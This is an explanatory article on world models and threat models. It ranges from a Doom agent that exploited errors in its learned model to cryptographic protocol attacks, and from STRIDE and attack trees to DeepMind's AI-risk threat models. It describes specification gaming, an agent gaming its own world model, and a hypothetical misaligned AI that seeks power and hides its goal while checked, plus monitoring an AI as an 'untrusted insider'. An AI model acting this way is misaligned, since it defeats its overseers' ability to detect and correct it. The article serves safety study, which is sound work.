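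The robot's two models are value equivalent for any v that assigns the same value to a parcel on the left as to one on the right. If the robot must not block a fire exit on the left, the swapped model understates the risk of driving fast.

The more policies and value functions a model has to handle, the fewer models are acceptable. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition function has 180 numbers that can vary freely. If the model has to give correct updates for every policy and three independent value functions, at most 140 can still vary, according to a formula that Grimm and colleagues proved. With ten such functions, only the true transition function is left.

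Grimm and colleagues also tested the principle on models too small to represent their environments fully. In three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, they trained some models to predict the next state and others to preserve the updates. They then planned with each model and tried the resulting policy in the actual environment. The models trained to preserve the updates led to better policies, especially when the models were very small. Grimm and colleagues think the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system whose model predicts only quantities that matter for planning.

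Value equivalence resembles adequacy for purpose, with the purpose specified as a set of policies and value functions, and it has a similar weakness. An agent could plan very well with a model that omits any harm the agent's reward ignores, but an inspector checking that model for the harm would not find it.

### How an agent exploited its own world model

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are each really worth 10 points, and the model's prediction for each is off by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest predicted score will average about 12.5, but the chosen plan will still earn 10. With 10,000 such plans, that average rises to almost 13.9, so a more thorough search widens the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

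In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent that exploited such errors. The agent had to dodge fireballs from monsters across a room in a version of the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counted as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers then practised entirely inside the imaginary game that the second network produced. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, such practice can be fast because a learned model can run faster than many ordinary simulated environments.

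In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imaginary monsters from firing. It could also make a fireball vanish as it started to form by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a controller can score well by reaching states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made such errors easier to find.

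To make cheating harder, they added randomness to the imaginary game through a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, and the best result on a public leaderboard was 820. So at the two lowest temperatures, a controller that was nearly perfect in the imaginary game did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, there was so little randomness that the imaginary monsters didn't fire no matter what the controller did, so cheating doesn't explain that result. At 1.15, the imaginary game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real one. With more randomness than that,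 the imaginary game was too hard to learn from.

Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they tested the controllers in the real game. The two settings with the highest imagined scores had the two lowest real scores. When a system's real failures are dangerous, its designers may not be able to run such tests, and a high score inside the model would then be poor evidence that the system is safe.

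### How to tell whether a system has a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber built their world model as a separate component, but many AI systems have no such component. A language model, for example, is trained only to predict the next piece of text. Oh calls a separate model of the environment "explicit" and predictive knowledge spread through a network's learned numbers "implicit". Researchers have looked for implicit world models both inside networks and in their behaviour.

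The best-known early search for a world model inside a network was the Othello-GPT study, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Gupta and Pruthi call this a landmark result in *Beyond World Models* (2026). Information can be readable from a network's activity even if the network never uses it, so researchers also alter the internal record of the board and check whether the network's moves change to match. Later work suggested that similar systems may learn a collection of rules of thumb instead of one clean model of the game.

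*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tested for world models through behaviour. The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through New York, then had them generate routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns. But a network with a coherent street map should also allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same junction, because the same streets are open from there. One network, trained on random drives, scored 100 per cent on this test when only the next turn was checked, but 50 per cent when longer continuations were checked as well. A network can give legal next turns without tracking its location, since the same turns are legal at many junctions.

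Vafa and colleagues also ran a detour test on the Othello networks, replacing some of the moves they chose with other legal ones. A network trained on artificially generated games kept playing almost perfectly legal games. One trained on championship games failed immediately, perhaps because champions reach only a narrow range of positions. So whether an Othello network has a world model depends on the games it learned from.

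In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues tried a similar approach with orbits. They trained a network on simulated planetary motion, and it predicted the planets' next positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the force acting on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its outputs. The formula was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning the single law that produced them.

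These tests show that accurate next-step prediction is weak evidence of a world model. How a model behaves after a detour, or on a new question about the same environment, is stronger evidence, because rules of thumb that fit the training data are less likely to work there.

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a genuine world model would not amount to understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone who enters 641 can track every domino and still not know why a particular one never falls. The reason is that 641 is prime. A defender could reply that "prime" can be a state in a more abstract world model, which would predict the result without simulating the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstract concept can count as a state, the claim that understanding means having a world model becomes hard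 to test. This is a fair objection to a theory of understanding, but it matters less to someone who only needs to predict what a system will do, because an abstract model's predictions can still be right or wrong.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a world model to be generally capable. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that contradicts this view for one broad class of agents.

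The theorem is about goals made of a sequence of steps, such as "reach the shelf, then return to the dock", and about either-or combinations of such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to a certain depth, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent. The theorem also assumes the following:

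- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the whole state.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and history.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the warehouse robot presses one button and then drives fast over a wet floor 100 times, with a new parcel each time. It succeeds if it presses green and drops at most k parcels, or if it presses red and drops more than k. The robot can't affect how many parcels it drops on these runs, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely result.

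If the true chance of a drop is 0.4, the robot has a 46 per cent chance of dropping at most 39 parcels and a 54 per cent chance of dropping at most 40. A perfect agent therefore presses red when k is 39 and green when k is 40. An agent with a δ of 0.1 must do the same, because pressing the wrong button in either case would make it succeed less than 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent. Someone who tries every value of k will see the robot switch to green at 40, and can infer that the chance of a drop is about 40/100.

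An experimenter can repeat this for every transition. In general, the estimate P̂ that the experimenter recovers from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the example, n is 201, one step for the button and two for each of the 100 runs. With P = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.052. This limit gets smaller as the agent becomes more competent or handles deeper goals.

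This doesn't apply to an agent that is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. A robot whose only goal is to avoid dropping the parcel in the current stage will always drive slowly, whether driving fast carries a 40 or a 20 per cent risk.

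The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the formula in the example allows an error of 0.0033, so an estimate of zero or of four times the true probability would satisfy it. This may be the most important limitation for accidents, because an agent can be competent at a great many tasks without having learned how likely a rare disaster is.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average when the agents performed well on average, which suggests the method can work when the proof's conditions are not met, at least in small environments.

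### Objections to the theorem and later results

The assumptions exclude many situations that matter for safety. They require that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake, but a robot that falls down a stairwell may never work again. Real environments also change, and agents usually see only part of them.

"Contain" can also suggest more than Richens and colleagues proved. The theorem shows that the agent's choices carry enough information to reconstruct the transition function, but not that the agent has a separate model inside it or uses one to plan. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say their result concerns the existence of a world model in the policy, not its use.

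The taxi networks found legal routes without a coherent map, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires competence at a wide range of goals. Nobody had shown that the networks had such competence. They had learned a narrow task, and their answers were inconsistent when they reached the same junction by different routes. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a system has a world model just because it performs well on familiar tasks.

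*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by letting the agent choose at random and see only part of the state. Randomness weakens the guarantee. For an agent that sees the whole state but chooses at random, the error bound in the parcel example rises from 0.052 to 0.078, and δ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, which makes the competence requirement easier to meet.

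*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to requiring the same level of competence on every goal. The paper considers agents that always make the same choice given the same goal and state. It proves that if such an agent is less than perfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which the agent falls short of the required level. This shows that competence at every depth is an unrealistic assumption, but it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, whose theorem covers goals up to a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of those goals.

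Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An engineer could then check the step a plan depends on, such as whether pressing a brake stops a robot, even if the agent is wrong about much else. When the agent is nearly perfect on those goals, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

But their algorithm needs the true probability of the transition as an input, so the engineer must already have measured it. If nobody has measured it, the engineer can still use the method of Richens and colleagues, which needs only the agent's choices. That method's estimate comes with a guarantee only if the engineer has other evidence that the agent is competent at the goals in the test.

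## What a threat model is

A threat model records which harms an engineer has decided to prevent and whether the engineer expects someone to cause them on purpose. It also records the engineer's assumptions about what an attacker can do and how harm could happen. A world model can help the engineer predict what a robot will do on a wet floor, but the engineer still has to decide which harms to prevent and whether to expect an attacker.

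### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a school receives the questions for a national exam a month early and keeps them in a locked cabinet in its office. Its threat model might look like this:

| Part | The school's answer |
|---|---|
| What needs protecting | The secrecy of the questions until the exam starts |
| Adversary and goal | A pupil who wants to read the questions early |
| Abilities | Up to £600 to spend, no skill with locks |
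| Knowledge | Where the cabinet is and who holds the key |
| Access | The building during school hours |
| Routes to harm | Opening the cabinet at night, bribing someone |
| Trusted | The head teacher |
| Out of scope | Fire, cheating in the exam room |

An adversary is an agent that chooses its actions to defeat a defence, so it is harder to plan for than an accident. Moving the papers to a higher shelf doesn't change how a pipe bursts, but if the school changes the lock, a pupil may respond by approaching the person who holds the new key.

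Security engineers call a person or component "trusted" if the defence fails when that person or component misbehaves, whether or not there is good evidence of honesty. The head teacher is trusted in this sense, because the lock can't stop someone who can open the cabinet at any time. A head whose career depends on exam results has a reason to leak the questions.

Fire is out of scope because it would destroy the questions without revealing them. The school still needs a plan for fires, but that plan will involve sprinklers and spare copies instead of locks.

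### Kerckhoffs's principle and the Dolev–Yao adversary

Cryptographers use the strictest threat models. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for military ciphers. The best known is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system, so its security has to depend only on the key. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a possible source of failure, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. An army that loses a key can issue a new one the same day, but replacing every cipher machine after the design leaks could take years.

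Kerckhoffs's principle covers what the adversary knows, and Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, also specified what the adversary can do. They studied public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to a user with that user's public key, but only the user's private key can decrypt it. Earlier work had mostly considered an eavesdropper who only listens. Dolev and Yao's "saboteur" can obtain any message on the network and can alter it, replace it or stop it from arriving. The saboteur is also an ordinary user who can start a conversation with anyone, but can't break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or learn another user's private key.

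Such an adversary can defeat a protocol without breaking any cipher. Suppose Alice encrypts a secret M with Bob's public key and sends it to him with both their names unencrypted. Bob confirms receipt by returning M encrypted with Alice's public key. Zoe, the saboteur, intercepts Alice's message, replaces Alice's name with her own and forwards it to Bob. Bob follows the protocol and returns M encrypted with Zoe's public key, so Zoe can read it.

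Alice and Bob can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encryption, next to M. If Zoe changes the name on the outside, Bob finds Alice's name on the inside and stops. Dolev and Yao proved that this version is secure against anything their saboteur can do.

Surprisingly, another layer of encryption makes the protocol insecure again. Write A(x) for x encrypted with Alice's public key, and suppose that Alice and Bob now encrypt M once, add the sender's name and encrypt the result a second time. Bob's reply is then A(A(M), Bob), and Zoe can extract M from it:

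1. Zoe intercepts the reply, adds her own name, encrypts the result with Alice's public key and sends it to Alice as a new message.
2. Alice removes the outer layer, finds Zoe's name there as expected, and removes the next layer. This leaves A(M) and Bob's name. Alice takes this for Zoe's secret and returns it, encrypted with Zoe's public key.
3. Zoe decrypts it and deletes Bob's name, which leaves A(M). She adds her own name, encrypts it with Alice's public key and sends it to Alice.
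4. Alice again removes two layers and returns M, encrypted with Zoe's public key.

The attack works because Zoe adds one layer each time and Alice removes two. In the single-layer version, the same trick gives Zoe only the encrypted message she already had.

Dolev and Yao found that a simple protocol that encrypts and decrypts without adding names is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. Every message between two users must carry at least one layer of their encryption, and a user composing a reply must never apply their private key without also applying their own public key. Alice and Bob's original protocol fails the second condition because Bob decrypts M and then encrypts it only with the other person's key.

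Dolev and Yao also count a protocol as insecure if an attack depends on luck, such as Alice happening to start a conversation with Bob later. They chose this definition because they were concerned with the worst case.

A proof of this kind covers every trick the rules allow the saboteur, including ones nobody has thought of, but nothing outside those rules. Suppose M can only be "yes" or "no", and the cipher always turns the same text into the same code. Zoe can then encrypt both words herself, each with Alice's name attached, and see which result matches Alice's message. This breaks the assumption that an encrypted message reveals nothing about its contents. She could also point a camera at Alice's screen. Dolev and Yao acknowledged that other kinds of sabotage could defeat any protocol.

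### STRIDE and the four questions

Most software is too complicated for such a proof, and its developers may have only a few hours to look for weaknesses. Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed a checklist for these developers in *The threats to our products*. The paper defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. It distinguished a threat from a vulnerability, which is a flaw that makes the threat possible, and from an attack, in which an intruder exploits the flaw. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and was unavailable to the public for over a decade.

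The checklist is called STRIDE, after the initials of its six kinds of threat. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's teams use it, matched each kind with the security property it violates. The examples below are for a school's database of marks.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A pupil logs in as a teacher |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a mark |
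| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A teacher changes a mark and denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A pupil reads another pupil's marks |
| Denial of service | Availability | The database crashes on results day |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A pupil's account gains a teacher's rights |

The STRIDE categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* points out that an attacker who gains extra privileges may use them to tamper with data. Overlap matters less in a list meant to prompt developers' thinking than in a scientific classification, where it would be a serious fault. Microsoft had earlier asked its developers to brainstorm, and Shostack found that they did much better with some structure.

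Kohnfelder and Garg also wrote that Microsoft could do very little to protect a system from an administrator who turns against it. They said product teams should still consider threats that software can't fully address, and give clear reasons for any they left unaddressed.

Shostack later organised the work around four questions, which he developed between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
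2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains he worded the third question broadly because a team doesn't always have to fix a problem. It can instead remove the risky feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. For example, a company that collects pictures of customers' identity cards may decide the pictures aren't worth protecting and stop asking for them.

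According to Tufts University, a group including practitioners and researchers wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto in 2020. Shostack was one of its 15 authors. Its section *What is threat modeling?* changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack thinks this helps beginners but draws attention away from how well the work turns out over the years. The Manifesto also warns against looking for a perfect representation of a system, because several representations may reveal different problems. Levins similarly advised biologists to use several models.

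Shostack observes in *Who Are “We”?* that software engineers and cryptographers mean different things by "threat model". In the older sense, "a network attacker" can be a complete answer to "What's your threat model?" In the newer sense, the answer is usually a set of diagrams and lists of what could go wrong with one system.

The newer kind of threat model also depends on who writes it. Shostack describes an attempt by Julia Slupska and Leonie Tanczer to analyse the risk of partner abuse through a smart lock. The usual methods assume a trustworthy administrator. But an abusive partner may be the administrator, or may demand the password, and the lock may notify him if the victim tries to restrict his access. He doesn't need to break into anything, because the lock works as its makers intended. Shostack adds that a company may dismiss such a case as rare, and that the usual methods don't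 help the victim discover the problem.

### Attack trees

A list of threats doesn't show which one a defender should deal with first. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, proposed drawing the adversary's goal as the top of a tree and the ways to achieve it as branches. Where any one branch is enough, the attack costs as much as the cheapest branch. Where the adversary needs all of them, the costs add up. A tree for the exam questions might look like this:

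- Read the questions early (any one of these is enough)
  - Open the cabinet at night (the adversary needs both steps)
    - Get into the office: £300
    - Open the lock (either method is enough)
      - Copy the key: £250
      - Hire someone to pick the lock: £400
  - Bribe the exams officer: £2,000
  - Bribe a worker at the printing company: £900

Copying the key is the cheaper way to open the lock, so the night-time route costs £300 + £250 = £550. This is the cheapest attack overall, and a pupil with £600 can afford it.

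Suppose the school replaces the cabinet with a safe that would cost £5,000 to open. The night-time route now costs £5,300, almost ten times as much as before. But the cost of the cheapest attack rises only from £550 to £900, because the adversary can go to the printing company instead, and an even better safe would not raise it further.

| Route | With the cabinet | With the safe | With the cabinet, if the printing worker would take £400 |
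|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet or safe at night | £550 | £5,300 | £550 |
| Bribe the exams officer | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Bribe a printing worker | £900 | £900 | £400 |
| Cheapest attack | £550 | £900 | £400 |

The last column changes only one assumption, about a person the school has never met, but the weakest point moves from the school's office to the printing company. Schneier gives a similar example of a safe whose owner an attacker could bribe for $20,000. If better pay raised the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack without special equipment would be to threaten the owner instead, which would cost only $60,000.

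Whether the school should buy the safe depends on the adversary. The safe makes every listed route too expensive for a pupil with £600, but a dishonest tutoring firm with £10,000 could still afford any of them. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that costs like these assume the attacker has to hire other people, and recommends drawing trees for several types of attacker. Skill also matters, because for a pupil who can pick locks, the night-time route to the cabinet would cost only the £300 needed to get into the office.

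Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, shows how people can focus on the wrong threat. An attacker could read a message much more easily by installing a program that recorded what the victim typed than by breaking the encryption. Longer keys would not prevent this, yet people worried about whether PGP's keys were long enough.

Schneier admits that the person who draws the tree may forget an attack. This omission can make the system look safer than it is, but never less safe, because adding a route can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but can't raise it. If the exams officer has an unprotected copy of the questions in her email, the true cost may be close to zero, whatever the tree shows. A tree covers only the routes that somebody listed, so it can't give the same kind of assurance as Dolev and Yao's proof, which covers every combination of the permitted actions.

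### Threats without an outside attacker

In AI safety, a threat model may describe an accident or treat the AI system itself as the adversary. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells developers to consider people who rely too much on wrong answers and people who try to manipulate the system. Developers often rank threats by multiplying how bad a failure would be by how likely it is, which can make a severe but rare failure seem unimportant. But if an AI system answers 2 billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,000 times a day. Microsoft therefore recommends ranking threats by severity and using likelihood to decide how to respond, for example with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

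The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "risk modelling" instead of "threat modeling", because the latter has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees with this choice, since "threat" implies that someone is making it and some AI risks have no clear culprit. However, the wider use of the term dates back to at least 1999, when Kohnfelder and Garg included accidents in their definition. Chin's distinction is still useful because a defence against an accident may fail against an adversary, so it should be clear which one a threat model assumes.

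### Development models and risk models

Rohin Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build a powerful AI system. A risk model describes how that system leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss. Speaking for himself and not for his employer, DeepMind, Shah argues that researchers need both parts and that both have to be about the same kind of system.

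In an older argument, an AI system that maximises some quantity takes power because power helps with almost any goal. This is a risk model without a development model. Researchers can derive remedies from it, such as building systems that don't maximise or that learn their goals from human behaviour, but they can't use it to judge whether anyone will build such a maximiser. Someone who expects powerful AI to come from large language models but has no account of how they would cause a catastrophe has the opposite problem. They can estimate how likely the development is but don't know what to fix.

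In Shah's example, engineers train neural networks on many different tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for example when a pandemic starts. The AI system adapts competently and still has a large effect, but no longer does what people want. This threat model suggests specific research, such as searching for situations where a system generalises badly, or examining a network to check that it has learned the intended concept. Shah thought it more likely than not that powerful AI would come about this way, but said the field did not yet have compelling threat models.

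### The DeepMind review of 2022

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed published threat models about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. Their review, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorts the threat models by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe.

One cause is specification gaming, in which the training process rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, if engineers reward a warehouse robot each time it scans a parcel at the right shelf, it might learn to scan the same parcel over and over. The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the rewards in training are correct but the system competently pursues a different goal in a new situation. If every shelf in the training warehouse stood under a red sign, the robot might learn to look for red signs. In a warehouse where only the fire exit had a red sign, it would then skilfully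 deliver parcels to the exit.

DeepMind draws a strict boundary between the two causes, counting feedback as good only if it rewards exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI system would have done. One wrong reward among millions would therefore make a failure count as specification gaming, even if that reward made no difference. DeepMind acknowledges that this is the main drawback of its definition.

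A misaligned system may cause a catastrophe by seeking power, or the catastrophe may come from complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off. Five of the threat models in the review combined both technical causes with power-seeking. The team found no published threat model in which goal misgeneralisation leads to catastrophe through many interacting systems, and said it would be interesting to see one.

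The accompanying *Threat Model Literature Review* judges each proposal by how well it helps researchers choose projects. It criticises Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for lacking a development model, which makes it hard to derive research questions from the report. Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims, gave each a probability and arrived at about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers like the division but suspect that it biases the overall probability downwards, because people hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100 per cent. If someone ought to be 99 per cent sure of each of six claims but cautiously writes 90 per cent, the overall probability falls from 94 to 53 per cent.

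Ajeya Cotra's threat model has a clear development model. She assumes that companies race to train powerful systems, that training on human feedback is enough to produce them, and that the companies take only the most obvious precautions. Readers can check each assumption against what companies do. In another threat model in the review, Shah treats any likely method of building powerful AI as a search through a huge number of possible programs. The search favours programs that behave like a planner with a world model. The catastrophe happens because the score the planner uses to choose differs from what its designers wanted.

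The DeepMind team then asked its members which threat model would most likely be the explanation if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. Their consensus was closest to Cotra's threat model. In the development model, engineers enlarge the neural networks of 2022 and train them further on human ratings of their outputs, without many more fundamental innovations. In the risk model, this training produces a system that plans towards a goal nobody intended, mainly because of goal misgeneralisation. The system seeks power and hides its goal by behaving well while people are checking. Important decision-makers don't understand the early warnings, and researchers find it hard to see what is happening inside the network.

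This consensus is about the most likely cause of a catastrophe if one happens. The team deliberately left out the probability that one will. They also tried to keep the story general, because each added detail made it more likely to be wrong.

### How DeepMind's threat model changed by 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader threat model for Google DeepMind. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that at least matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by who, if anyone, is the adversary, because that largely determines which defences will work.

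| Area | Adversary | Example | In scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker gets help to attack a power station | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI system | The system gives convincing answers that it knows are false | Yes |
| Mistakes | None | The system overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair | No |
| Structural risks | None in particular | Competition leads many companies to neglect safety | No |

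The 2022 review left out harm from people's decisions about how to use AI, while the 2025 paper gives misuse equal standing with misalignment. The 2025 paper also defines misalignment more broadly than the power-seeking in the consensus threat model. Its definition covers any case in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, with "knowingly" used broadly enough to include a learned bias that works like an instinct.

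The development model also changed from a description of one training method to a set of assumptions with practical consequences. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour defences that engineers can add to present methods quickly. They also assume that abilities will not jump when the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. That lets them test defences as systems improve, without planning for an arbitrarily capable system.

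The largest change is in their proposed defence against a misaligned system. The first line of defence is still to train the system to have the right goals. The second is meant to limit the harm if this fails, by treating the system as an "untrusted insider". Engineers restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does, as a bank might do with an employee who could be a thief. In terms of the school example, the AI system moves from the row for trusted people to the row for adversaries. For misuse, Shah and colleagues similarly suggest giving the team that tests the defences full knowledge of how they work, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle.

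A later commenter on DeepMind's post, who uses its categories in talks, still endorsed the 2022 consensus threat model but was unsure how likely large language models were to pursue goals consistently enough to deceive their trainers. Chin has since written out causal paths for a wider set of risks, including gradual loss of control and geopolitical risk. Each path leads from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI system with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

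### A causal path or the scope of a promise

The DeepMind consensus describes a causal path, while Dolev and Yao's threat model defines which attackers a security proof covers, so researchers improve them in different ways. A cryptographer can make a proof more valuable by assuming a stronger adversary, even if no real attacker is that strong, because the proof then covers every weaker attacker too. Assuming greater abilities for the AI system doesn't improve a causal path in the same way, and it makes the path less believable if the development model gives no reason to expect those abilities.

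A defence that blocks one causal path also doesn't guarantee protection against others. A reliable way to detect hidden goals would block one step in the DeepMind consensus, but a system could still do great harm without hiding anything. The "untrusted insider" of 2025 is closer to the cryptographic use, since the second line of defence is supposed to hold whatever goal the system has. But nobody can list everything that a system with the skills of the top 1 per cent of adults might try, the way Dolev and Yao could for their saboteur, so the defence can't come with the same kind of proof.

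"Out of scope" can mislead for the same reason. In a cryptographic proof it means only that the guarantee doesn't apply, but readers of an account of how a catastrophe could happen may take it to mean that the risk is small. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes partly because they consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They leave out structural risks, however, because each tends to need its own solution and because one developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. Neither reason gives a government grounds to think that structural risks are unlikely.

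## How a threat model differs from a world model

A world model predicts what would probably follow from an action, while a threat model sets out which harms and adversaries a defence has to deal with. The two can lead to opposite verdicts on the same defence. Suppose parcels pass through a customs depot on 20 lanes, each carrying 5 per cent of the traffic. Inspectors find every bad parcel on 19 of the lanes but never check lane 7.

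If 1 parcel in 1,000 is bad, and bad parcels are equally common on every lane, then 1 parcel in 20,000 is bad and gets through (0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005). A depot that handles 2 million parcels a year would miss 100 of its 2,000 bad ones. But a smuggler who knows about lane 7 and can choose his lane will always get his parcels through.

The inspectors could instead draw the unchecked lane at random each morning. They would still check 95 per cent of parcels, and would still miss 1 in 20,000 if bad parcels arrive at random. But a smuggler who doesn't know the day's draw would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting a bad parcel through. No other way of choosing the lane can improve on this. One lane goes unchecked every day, so the 20 lanes' chances of being skipped add up to 100 per cent, and at least one lane must have a chance of 5 per cent or more. If the inspectors skipped lane 7 on half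 of all days out of habit, a smuggler who noticed would succeed half the time.

The smuggler's chance therefore depends on what the depot assumes he knows.

| What the smuggler knows | His chance if lane 7 is always unchecked | His chance with a daily draw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| Yesterday's unchecked lane was one of four | 25% | 5% |
| Yesterday's unchecked lane | 100% | 5% |
| Today's unchecked lane | 100% | 100% |

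The result of the daily draw must stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The depot can publish its procedure, but the draw is useless if a clerk tells the smuggler today's lane. It also fails if the smuggler has the budget to lose 19 parcels, because he can send one down each lane and be certain that one gets through.

The depot's records would not reveal a smuggler using lane 7, which the inspectors don't check. He could send 100 bad parcels a year down it, doubling the number that get through, and the inspectors would still find 1 bad parcel in 1,000 on the lanes they do check, as their world model predicts.

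### Expected loss and greatest loss

We can state the contrast in general terms. Let L(d, x) be the loss if the defender chooses defence d and event x happens. Then

expected loss = sum over all x of P(x) × L(d, x)

greatest loss = the largest L(d, a) for any a in A

The world model supplies P, the probability of each event, and the threat model supplies A, the set of actions open to the adversary. In the depot, the event x and the action a are each the lane that a bad parcel takes, and the loss is the chance that it gets through. If inspectors always skip lane 7, the loss is 1 on that lane and 0 on the others, so the expected loss is 0.05 and the greatest loss is 1. If they draw the skipped lane each day, the loss is 0.05 on every lane, so the expected and greatest losses are both 0.05.

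An average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so the greatest loss over A is an upper limit on the expected loss for every distribution over A. A proof against all allowed adversaries therefore doesn't need probabilities. The limit doesn't apply to anything outside A, such as a clerk who reveals the draw when the threat model assumes it stays secret.

Adding a newly discovered action to A can raise the greatest loss but never lower it, whereas adding a newly discovered kind of event to a world model can raise or lower the expected loss. The expected loss can fall because the probabilities must still add up to 1 and the new event may be less harmful than the others.

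Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how to divide limited resources between sites when the damage at each site depends linearly on the resources the defender puts there. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

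Suppose a bad parcel would do £100,000 of damage at either of two depots. Each extra inspector reduces the damage by £10,000 at the north depot, which has better scanners, and by £5,000 at the south depot. The customs service has six extra inspectors, and a random bad parcel is equally likely to arrive at either depot.

| Extra inspectors | Damage at north | Damage at south | Expected damage | Greatest damage |
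|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 north, 0 south | £40,000 | £100,000 | £70,000 | £100,000 |
| 2 north, 4 south | £80,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |

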